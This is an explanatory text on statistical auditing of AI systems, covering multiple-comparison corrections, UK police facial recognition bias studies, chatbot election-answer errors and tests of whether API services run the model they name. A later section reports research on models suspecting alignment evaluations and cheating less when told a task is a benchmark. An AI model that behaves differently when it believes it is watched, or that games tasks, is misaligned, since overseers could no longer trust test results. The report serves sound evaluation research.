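A full audit under the city's rules makes 20 comparisons: one sex with the other, six racial or ethnic categories with the most selected category, and 13 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity with the most selected combination. If the tests were independent and each used the 5% level, a fair tool would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, as in the earlier example of 20 requirements. The real chance is lower because the groups overlap, but it is still well above 5%.

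The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

Using a stricter significance level reduces the test's power. A test that had an 80% chance of detecting a real disparity at the 5% level has only a 41% chance at the 0.25% level. To restore the 80% chance, the auditor needs 90% more data in every group, which may be impossible to get for the smallest groups.

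Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a less strict aim in 1995. Their method limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the groups that the auditor flags. For 20 tests and a limit of 5%:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its own threshold, and flag that group and all those before it.

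Suppose the seven smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002, 0.004, 0.008, 0.011, 0.03 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor flags seven groups. The Benjamini-Hochberg method flags five, because the fifth p-value, 0.011, is below its threshold of 0.0125, and the sixth, 0.03, is above its threshold of 0.015. Bonferroni flags two.

If 5 of the 20 groups really face a disparity that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time, the Benjamini-Hochberg method detects each disparity a little over half the time. The method suits deciding which groups to investigate further, since wasting one investigation in 20 does little harm. For a public accusation or a fine, the stricter Bonferroni correction is easier to defend. Bonferroni's guarantee also holds however the tests are related, while Benjamini-Hochberg's requires them to be independent or related in certain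 ways.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusion from the city's larger example. The p-value of 0.009 for Black applicants comes from one of six comparisons with white applicants. Bonferroni's threshold for six tests is 0.0083, so the result narrowly misses significance, and none of the other five comes close. But if the auditor had set out to test only whether the tool disadvantages Black applicants, there would be one test and no correction would be needed. The auditor has to write down the comparisons before seeing the data. Otherwise, an employer could make a disparity non-significant by adding irrelevant comparisons, and a critic could make one look significant by reporting only the worst result.

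### Auditing many overlapping groups at once

The Bonferroni correction loses power when groups overlap, because it allows for 20 separate chances of error although many of the errors occur together. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) addresses this by using the bootstrap to measure how far the estimates for all groups differ from their true values at the same time.

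In a simple version, the auditor calculates each group's disparity and its standard error, then repeats the calculation on thousands of resampled data sets. In each one, the auditor records the largest error across all the groups, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest errors becomes the multiplier for every group's interval. With 20 unrelated groups, the multiplier would be about 3.0, almost the same as Bonferroni's. It would be smaller if the groups overlapped, and close to 1.96 if they overlapped almost completely.

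The auditor can use the results to flag groups for which a model performs badly, or to certify that it performs adequately for others. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts reoffending, where the concern is a group with an unusually high rate of false positives. The method also works for infinitely many groups, such as every possible age range, so an auditor can look for the worst-treated group without choosing in advance which groups to test.

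The guarantee holds only for large samples, and an interval for a group with few members will still be wide. It also covers only groups that the auditor can define from the recorded data. If nobody recorded disability, the auditor can't use the method to certify that a model treats disabled people fairly. The method analyses a sample that has already been collected, so unlike the adaptive audits of Zhou and colleagues, it can't guide the collection of more data where a problem seems likely.

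### An audit of language models in hiring

A disparity in selection rates between two groups doesn't show what caused it, since the applicants may differ in experience or qualifications. Researchers can rule out this explanation by assigning names at random to otherwise comparable résumés.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b, all since replaced by newer versions. On average, the models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications and gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that, at a given cut-off score, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

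With so many résumés, chance is a poor explanation for a gap of this size. But if one group's hiring rate were 50% and another's 47%, the impact ratio would be 0.94, so the four-fifths rule would not flag the difference. For a single employer with 200 applicants in each group, a significance test would detect a three-point gap less than 10% of the time. A company that screens millions of people with the same model could still turn away tens of thousands of them because of that gap.

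The results also show why auditors should examine combinations of race and sex. Black women and Black men received opposite treatment, so an audit that compared only Black and white applicants could average out much of the disparity.

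## What did the tests of British police facial recognition establish?

In live facial recognition, cameras on a street or a police van scan passing faces, and software compares each one with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and alerts officers if the score reaches a set threshold. The officers then compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person.

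Testers measure how often people on the watchlist trigger a correct alert when they walk past (the correct-match rate) and how often people not on it trigger an alert (the false-match rate). Raising the threshold for an alert lowers both rates.

British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. In 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not checking its facial recognition software for bias. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) later commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute.

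### Seven people in the first test

For *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), NPL recruited 405 people, mostly through agencies for film extras. They walked past police cameras about ten times each during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL then replayed the video against about 178,000 police custody photos of other people. This set was roughly 20 times the size of any watchlist the police had used, which made false matches common enough to study.

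The table counts the people who had at least one false match. The column headings give each group's share of the roughly 4,000 walks past the cameras.

| Threshold | People falsely matched | Asian (26%) | Black (29%) | White (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60, adjusted to detect more faces | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
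| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance at 0.56 and 0.58 but not at 0.60, the software's default. He concluded that false matches were "equitable" at 0.60 and above, and recommended that the police stay in that range.

By his criteria, a system is equitable if the groups' results do not differ, differ but not significantly, or differ too little to matter in practice. The second criterion treats a lack of evidence as proof of fairness, so a system passes more easily when the test records fewer errors.

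With only seven people falsely matched, a system could very easily pass the test despite a racial disparity. If false matches fell on people at random, each of the seven would have a 29% chance of being Black. At least four would be Black 11% of the time, and at least five 2.5% of the time, so a significant result required at least five. If Black people were twice as likely as everyone else to be falsely matched, the test would detect the disparity only 15% of the time. Even if they were four times as likely, it would miss the disparity more than half the time.

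Three of the seven falsely matched people were Black, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 82% for the Black share of falsely matched people. The data are compatible with Black people being about a quarter as likely as everyone else to be falsely matched, or nearly 11 times as likely. The Met has stated that the system's performance was "the same across race and gender", but the test could not establish that for false matches.

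None of the seven was white, although white people made up 45% of the walks. This would happen by chance 1.5% of the time. Since anyone can find an odd pattern by looking for one afterwards, it is fairer to test all three groups at once. An exact test of the 4-3-0 split gives a p-value of about 0.017, which is significant at the 5% level that Mansfield used. He does not give a p-value for his own conclusion.

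The imbalance by age is much clearer. All seven were between 21 and 30, an age group that made up 26% of the walks. If age made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 12,000, so the result would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of groups. Yet Mansfield also classed false matches as equitable by age at this threshold.

He notes that he made no correction for multiple tests. This made an "equitable" verdict harder for the police to get, because a correction would have made significant differences rarer. The software correctly matched Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time, a difference very close to the cut-off for significance (p = 0.051). The interval for that gap runs from roughly zero to 14 percentage points.

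The police have a better argument on the criterion about practical consequences. At a threshold of 0.60, Mansfield expected a watchlist of 10,000 people to produce about one false alert for every 6,000 people who walked past, and a watchlist of 1,000 to produce about one for every 60,000. A higher threshold protects the public because fewer people of any group are wrongly flagged. But results at lower thresholds, where there is more data, suggest that the remaining errors do not fall equally on all groups.

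### Eight of ten false alerts in London

Real deployments also produced few false alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the technology led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, eight of them on Black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the Met's assessment that these figures came from "a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant".

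A small sample can give a significant result if the imbalance is large enough. Whether eight out of ten is significant depends on the expected number, which depends on the Black share of the population that the Met used for comparison.

| Black share of the comparison population | Chance of at least 8 in 10 |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (London residents in the 2021 census) | 0.0004% |
| 25% | 0.04% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
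| 50% | 5.5% |

The Met's statement holds only if at least about half of the comparison population was Black. A two-sided test, which also allows for an imbalance in the other direction, lowers that threshold to 44%.

The statement quoted by the BBC does not name a comparison population. London's residents would be a poor choice because the Met does not send its vans to random places. Research by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, found that more than half of deployments took place in areas with an above-average share of Black residents (London Assembly's *Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026)), though an area can be above London's average and still be far from half Black. The best comparison would be the people who walked past. The system deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match, so the Met probably has no ethnic breakdown of them, but it could estimate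 one by having staff classify a random sample of passers-by.

The Met may instead have compared the false alerts with its watchlists or with everyone the system flagged. One argument for this is that a false alert occurs only when a passer-by resembles someone on the watchlist, so a list with many Black people could produce more false alerts on Black passers-by even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. The software would then not be at fault, but Black passers-by would still face a higher risk of a wrongful stop.

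The police consider ten errors in three million scans a very good record, and none of the errors led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, calls live facial recognition "a mass surveillance tool". It objects to the scanning itself, so more accurate software would not resolve its objection.

### The Police National Database

Detectives also use facial recognition after a crime, to search the Police National Database for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested an algorithm made by the company Cognitec. When it searched for people who were not in the database, the software wrongly returned a match for 5.5% of Black subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 0.04% of white subjects. This disparity is far too large to be due to chance.

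In 1,000 such searches per group, about 55 Black people would get a false match, compared with fewer than one white person. An auditor would need only about 140 searches per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

A false match in the database gives investigators a lead that a trained operator is supposed to check, so most false matches should go no further, but the check can fail. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

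Police leaders first raised the database's matching threshold to reduce the bias, then lowered it again. A higher threshold also removes correct matches, so detectives lose genuine leads. But lowering the threshold put more of the burden of finding those leads back on the people most likely to be falsely matched.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published the study in December 2025, along with a test of a replacement algorithm from Idemia (Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025)). It had bought the new algorithm and planned to try it in police work early in 2026. Police chiefs reissued training and guidance on manual checks and updated their equality assessments. The government asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use facial recognition, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, began examining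 the bias.

Replacing the algorithm is a much stronger remedy than reminding staff to be careful, since operators see only the candidates that the software returns. According to the Home Office's *Summary*, the new algorithm can run at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance", but the first NPL test gives readers reason to ask how large a difference could have gone undetected. An equivalence test with a margin set in advance would answer this.

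### Two studies of the same system in Essex

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. At first, the force had only weak evidence that the software was fair. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, critics of the force's equality assessment pointed out in May 2025 that the assessment relied on tests of other companies' algorithms. The American standards agency NIST also had no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight had cited.

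Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* adds that the force had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false matches equitable. That number came from Mansfield's test of NEC's software. Different companies' software produces similarity scores on different scales, so a safe threshold for one doesn't indicate a safe threshold for another.

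By then the force had commissioned two studies of its own system, one from the University of Cambridge and one from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The Cambridge researchers had 188 paid actors walk past working police vans in Chelmsford, which gave 2,251 observations. NPL ran the Corsight software on its 2022 video and reported the study in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

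| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Correct matches at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black and white people's correct-match rates | About 10 points higher for Black people | 90.8% and 87.6% |
| Significant difference in correct matches by ethnicity? | Yes | No |
| False matches | 6, of which 4 on Black people | 7, from 3 people, of whom 2 were Black |

Both studies found higher rates of correct matches for Black people, although news reports presented the results as contradictory. One result can be significant and another not without any real conflict between them. The differences may also be similar in size. Percentage points are hard to compare because the studies' overall rates are so different, so it helps to use odds, the number of correct matches for each miss. If Cambridge's rates were 58% for Black people and 48% for white people, the odds would be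 about 1.5 times as high for Black people. NPL's rates give a ratio of 1.4.

NPL's figures also contain stronger evidence of a difference than its verdict suggests. The software correctly matched Black men 94.3% of the time and white men 86.5% of the time. NPL tested all six combinations of ethnicity and sex together and got a p-value of 0.15. It used analysis of variance, which normally assumes that results vary equally within every group, but they varied much less among Black men than among white men. Comparing these two groups directly, using NPL's published standard errors, gives a gap of 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. The p-value is about 0.002, or 0.04 after a Bonferroni correction for all 15 possible pairs of groups.

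Part of that gap may come from differences between the locations. NPL points out that more Black participants attended the Piccadilly Circus deployment, where the correct-match rate was highest for everyone. NPL could have checked this by comparing groups within each deployment.

People may also disagree about whom a higher correct-match rate harms. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black, and that this "warrants further investigation". But if the person on the watchlist is a missing child, a higher rate is an advantage. NPL considers false alerts the greater concern, because they can lead officers to stop people they were not looking for.

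### Were the false matches in Essex due to chance?

Black people made up about a quarter of the Cambridge volunteers but four of the six false matches. If each false match had a 25% chance of falling on a Black person, the probability of four or more would be

15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ = 0.038

The Cambridge researchers wrote that the imbalance was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". The result is statistically significant but fragile, because the p-value would have been 0.056 if Black people had made up 28% of the sample instead of 25%.

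The calculation also assumes that the six false matches are independent. Each volunteer walked past about 12 times on average, and someone who resembles a person on the watchlist may trigger false alerts repeatedly. Wilding and Booth write of six misidentified people, in which case the p-value of 0.038 is about right. But if two Black volunteers had caused two false matches each and two other volunteers one each, two of the four misidentified people would be Black, which would happen by chance 26% of the time.

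In NPL's test, the software produced seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, six of them on Black people. Treating the alerts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.002. But the published averages imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven, on half of her ten walks. If we count people instead of alerts, two of the three people wrongly flagged were Black, and the p-value rises to 0.19. NPL avoided treating repeated alerts on one person as independent by calculating a rate for each person and then comparing people.

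It also acknowledged that seven alerts were too few to reveal a difference between groups, but still classed the system as equitable at this threshold. At threshold 50, where ten people had false alerts, the difference was significant. The false-match rate was 1.71% for Black people, 0.20% for Asian people and zero for white people. At threshold 40, the rates were 6.98%, 3.27% and 0.30%. As in the first test, the disparity stops being significant at about the threshold where there are too few false alerts to detect one.

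NPL had made its criterion about practical consequences more precise since 2023. It now judged whether a significant difference would matter by using national police guidance that false alerts should generally stay below 1 in 1,000. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, the false alert rate for Black women would exceed that limit at threshold 50. With 1,800, close to the size of Essex's lists, their estimated rate is about 1 in 3,700, so NPL classed the system as equitable at that setting despite the significant difference. This standard is clearer than non-significance alone because anyone can dispute the limit. But it allows one group's false alert rate to be many times another's, as long as both stay below the limit.

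Essex Police states in *Live Facial Recognition*, its account of the two studies, that neither found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' comment on chance, or with NPL's results at threshold 50 and below.

### The pause and the restart

Essex Police paused its use of the system on 26 August 2025 and has given more than one reason. The force publicly attributes the pause to the Cambridge study. Its own review, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), also describes three false alerts in nine days that month and dates the pause to the last of them.

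The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit it had carried out in November. The ICO gave the force a "reasonable" level of assurance on data protection, but told it to reduce the accuracy and bias risks before resuming. It also recommended that all forces routinely test for bias.

An independent ethics committee had advised the force in November 2025 not to ignore either study and to bring the two research teams together to work out why their results differed (ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025)). This was good advice, because the disagreement looks much smaller when the estimates are compared side by side.

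The Cambridge report recommended lowering the threshold, which could narrow the gap in correct matches. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going below 50, because there would be more false alerts, or above 55, because the system would miss more wanted people. He thought 51 was possible but that the gain might not be worth the extra false alerts. The force kept 55, the setting it had used from the start.

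Essex Police's system now rejects watchlist pictures with faces less than 100 pixels wide, and waits for a larger image of a passing face before searching. Corsight also updated its algorithm and told the force that the disparity had shrunk. The force now reviews alerts and their outcomes by age, sex and ethnicity every quarter.

The force resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports the company's announcement that the system had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. This is weak evidence of improvement. Before the pause, Jennings counted four false alerts in about 2.59 million faces, or one in 650,000. If that rate had not changed, the force would have had a 58% chance of seeing none in 353,000 scans. The force's published list of deployments also includes one unexplained "incorrect intervention",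 on a day with no incorrect alerts.

Other figures on the same website need correcting. Essex Police reports four false alerts from scanning "more than 108,000 faces", but it had carried out 76 deployments, and one in October 2024 scanned 39,401 faces. It also equates a risk of "less than 0.2%" with one false alert in 57,000 faces. The correct percentage is about 0.002%, as 0.2% would mean one false alert in 500 faces.

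According to the website, poor-quality pictures caused all four false alerts. But in Jennings's account of the last one, the file was more than twice the recommended size, though it showed a missing child in profile. The software gave the match a score of 75, while no false alert in NPL's test had scored above 61. Neither raising the threshold by a few points nor rejecting small files would have prevented this error.

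Big Brother Watch called the episode a "fiasco" and argued that the force had not properly tested the system before deploying it. The force says in its defence that it commissioned two independent studies, paused its use of the system when one of them suggested bias, and published both. Both points are fair. Few organisations that use AI on the public have released this much data about their errors, but Essex Police scanned more than two million faces before it had these results.

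### What the High Court decided

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's use of live facial recognition in the High Court, which ruled on the case on 21 April 2026. In February 2024, the Met's system had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

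The High Court's press summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) sets out a narrow legal question. The claimants argued that the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, after Thompson's stop, left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. Too much discretion would breach the rights to private life, free expression and assembly, because any limits on those rights must have a clear basis in law. The two judges dismissed the claim because the policy restricts deployments to defined situations, sets criteria for watchlists and requires approval by senior officers, which they found was enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

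The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the policy was proportionate, and they brought no claim under the equality duty, one of the grounds on which Bridges had won. The judges stressed that they were not assessing the merits of the technology. They accepted that a policy could be unlawful because it authorised discrimination, but the arguments and evidence did not persuade them that this one was. They did not have to decide whether eight out of ten false alerts was a significant imbalance, or whether a non-significant result is enough to call a system fair.

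The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, welcomed the judgment as confirmation that the force was acting lawfully. In the same statement, he called the technology "highly accurate", citing 12 false alerts in more than three million faces the year before (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). The court ruled only on whether the policy was lawful, and the accuracy claim rests on the Met's own data. Someone the system wrongly flags could still bring a case under the equality duty and ask how the force tested for bias.

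## Does the result hold for the system people use?

The two tests of Essex Police's facial recognition software, one on replayed video and one with working police vans, gave correct-match rates of 89.3% and 50.7%. A confidence interval around either figure would have missed the other by a wide margin, because it covers only one of two kinds of error:

observed rate − rate in real use = (observed rate − true rate under test conditions) + (true rate under test conditions − rate in real use)

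The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is bias from the test conditions, which stays the same however many answers the auditor marks. This bias arises when the auditor uses a different interface or version from the public, when users ask different questions from the auditor's, or when the system behaves differently under test.

### Seven chatbots before the midterms

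Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports a test of seven AI chatbots and search tools before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit's contractor took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude was wrong or outdated a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot a quarter of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) includes an example in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

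Anthropic disputed part of this, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, which programmers use to send questions straight to a model. Most voters would use the website or app. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

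Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but the interface would need to have a very large effect to explain Claude's result. If half of Claude's answers came through the developer interface, its error rate there would have to be about 57% for its rate on the web to be as low as ChatGPT's 10%. The strength of the nonprofit's reply depends on how many answers it compared. With 100 questions on each interface and error rates of about a third, the margin of error for the difference is ±13 percentage points. Asking the same questions on both interfaces would usually reduce that margin of error, and an equivalence test with a stated margin would give "comparable" a definite meaning.

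The 13.9% figure also averages over chatbots, while each voter probably uses only one or two of them. If all seven gave the same number of answers, the four without published rates were wrong about 7% of the time on average. If most voters use ChatGPT or Google's tools, they therefore probably encounter an error rate well below 13.9%. The chatbots gave a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

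A different criterion can also change the figure. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer can still be accurate, so this result doesn't contradict the 13.9%.

### Is the service running the model it names?

Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, so October's error rate may already be out of date. Providers can also change a model without telling anyone. They may quantise it (store its internal numbers less precisely to save money), fine-tune it, or add a watermark to its text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that detects such changes from the outputs alone.

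The null hypothesis is that the service's answers come from the same probability distribution as those of a reference copy of the model. The test works as follows:

1. The auditor picks about 25 prompts and collects an average of ten answers to each from the reference copy and ten from the service.
2. For any two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment.
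3. It averages these matches over pairs from the reference copy, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs with one answer from each.
4. It calculates the distance between the two sources: reference average + service average − 2 × mixed average.
5. It shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates the distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.

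If the service runs the same model, mixed pairs match about as often as pairs from the same source, and the distance is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers match at 20% of positions on average, two answers from the service at 24%, and mixed pairs at 20%. The distance is then 20 + 24 − 40 = 4 points, and the shuffles show how often chance would produce a distance that large. The test doesn't require anyone to decide whether an answer is correct, so it avoids the marking errors that affect failure rates.

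In simulations with open models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions at the 5% level. It was much weaker against the mildest change, a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another, the test always detected the swap, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

They then tested 31 commercial services through which nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Running a model in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision is a common and mild change, so they flagged a service only if its answers differed from both versions of Meta's model. The test flagged 11 services: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. At the 1% significance level they used, one would expect fewer than one false alarm among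 the 31. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. On coding problems, the distance between two services was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy, so an auditor who finds a difference still has to measure the failure rate again to learn whether the model is worse.

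Passing the test doesn't prove that the service is faithful. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantisation, yet its services passed every test. Either it had not quantised these models or the test missed the change. (The paper discloses that Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that the company did not see the results before publication.) Certifying a service would take an equivalence test, with a maximum allowed distance as the margin.

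Auditors can run their own reference copy of Llama because Meta publishes the model, but for a closed model such as GPT-5 they have to use answers from the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used such answers to check "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It applied the test of Gao and colleagues to three resellers and compared the results with those of LLMmap, a method that identifies models by characteristic patterns in their answers. At one reseller, the products sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official models on mathematics and science questions. The two methods broadly agreed, which strengthens the finding because they have different weaknesses. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service, since the test covers only the prompts the auditor sampled.

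Anthropic's objection in the dispute over Claude's voting answers was about the safeguards around the model. Those safeguards can differ between two interfaces that run the same model, so using the same model would not have settled the dispute.

### When the model suspects a test

The test conditions can also affect the model's behaviour directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it a chance to misbehave.

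Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 such trials and the model misbehaves in 100 of them, an observed rate of 1% with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 1.2%. Suppose also that the model suspects a test in 96% of the trials, leaving 400 in which it doesn't, and that real users' requests never make it suspicious. If suspicion makes no difference, the rate in real use is 1%. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, all 100 failures come from those 400 trials, and the rate in real use is 25%. If it misbehaves only when it suspects a test, the rate in real use is zero.

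With a million trials, the confidence interval would shrink to ±0.02 points, but the total count would still allow any rate in real use from 0 to 25%. The auditor can narrow this range by analysing the 400 unsuspicious trials separately, but only if the auditor can identify them, and a model may not mention its suspicion. The least suspicious trials may also differ in other ways, such as by offering less temptation.

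A model's suspicion that it is being tested need not change its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators used tools for reading the model's internal states. They connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An auditor would need that information to correct the failure rate.

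Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The direction of this influence seems to vary. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one unusual task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

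Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This suggests that some models do badly because they misunderstand what the test is for. The comparison with real use depends on how well the researchers matched the situations, since harder test cases would also produce a gap.

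Auditors therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed allowance to every failure rate. They could run the same trials with and without signs of a test and report how much the rate changes. A provider could also deliberately treat auditors differently from users, and a larger sample wouldn't reveal that either.

More realistic tests reduce the problem at its source. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, estimates how often a new model will misbehave in real use by simulating its deployment. Models in these simulations suspected a test about as often as they did in real use, unlike in traditional evaluations. For 8 of 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate in real use did. It also predicted the new rate better than a set of challenging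 prompts did for 4 of 4 such kinds. If the methods were equally good, results at least this favourable would occur 11% and 6% of the time, respectively, so the evidence is promising but limited.

### How far would real use have to differ?

An auditor often can't measure the bias but can calculate how large it would have to be to change the verdict. Suppose the billing assistant fails on 60 of 2,000 questions, or 3.0%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 3.7%, so the assistant passes even if the provider has to prove a rate of at most 5%. Since 5/3.7 is about 1.35, the verdict holds unless the failure rate in real use is more than 35% higher than under test conditions. With ten times as many questions and the same failure rate, the upper limit would fall to 3.2% and this margin would rise to about 56%, but even an unlimited sample would raise it only to 67%.

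It is often easier to think about kinds of question that the test left out. If they make up a share *s* of real use and the assistant fails on a share *q* of them, while its rate on the tested kinds is *p*, then

rate in real use = (1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q*

This reaches the 5% tolerance when *s* = (0.05 − *p*)/(*q* − *p*).

| Failure rate on untested questions | Share of real use that breaks the tolerance, if the tested rate is 3.0% | Same, if the tested rate is 3.7% |
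|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 21% |
| 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 30% | 7% | 5% |
| 50% | 4% | 3% |

If the vendor starts selling subscriptions in November and the assistant gets 20% of the questions about them wrong, the pass is in doubt once those questions reach 8% of the total. The auditor doesn't know that error rate in advance, but can report the table and let the customer judge which row is plausible.

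This kind of calculation is also useful for comparing models. In Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, the rates were 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. If test awareness lowered only Mythos 5.2's rate, its true rate would need to be just 1.07 times the measured rate to exceed Opus 5.5's, but nearly 13 times to exceed Mythos 5's. In the experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often without the line about a benchmark. A bias of that size would put Mythos 5.2's rate well above Opus 5.5's but still far below Mythos 5's.

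### What monitoring after release can add

Monitoring replaces some of these assumptions with data. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They argue that tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which can't reproduce the variety of real use. Monitoring can show whether a system works as expected in practice, track unforeseen outputs, and reveal unexpected consequences of using it in a new setting. The report collects experts' views and does not measure how well any monitoring method works.

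For the billing assistant, the easiest useful check is the mix of questions. The vendor can count how many are about subscriptions without marking any answers, and the table shows roughly how large their share must be to require a new test. The auditor can then mark a random sample of those questions to estimate the missing failure rate. The sequential methods described earlier let the auditor repeat such checks without accumulating false alarms.

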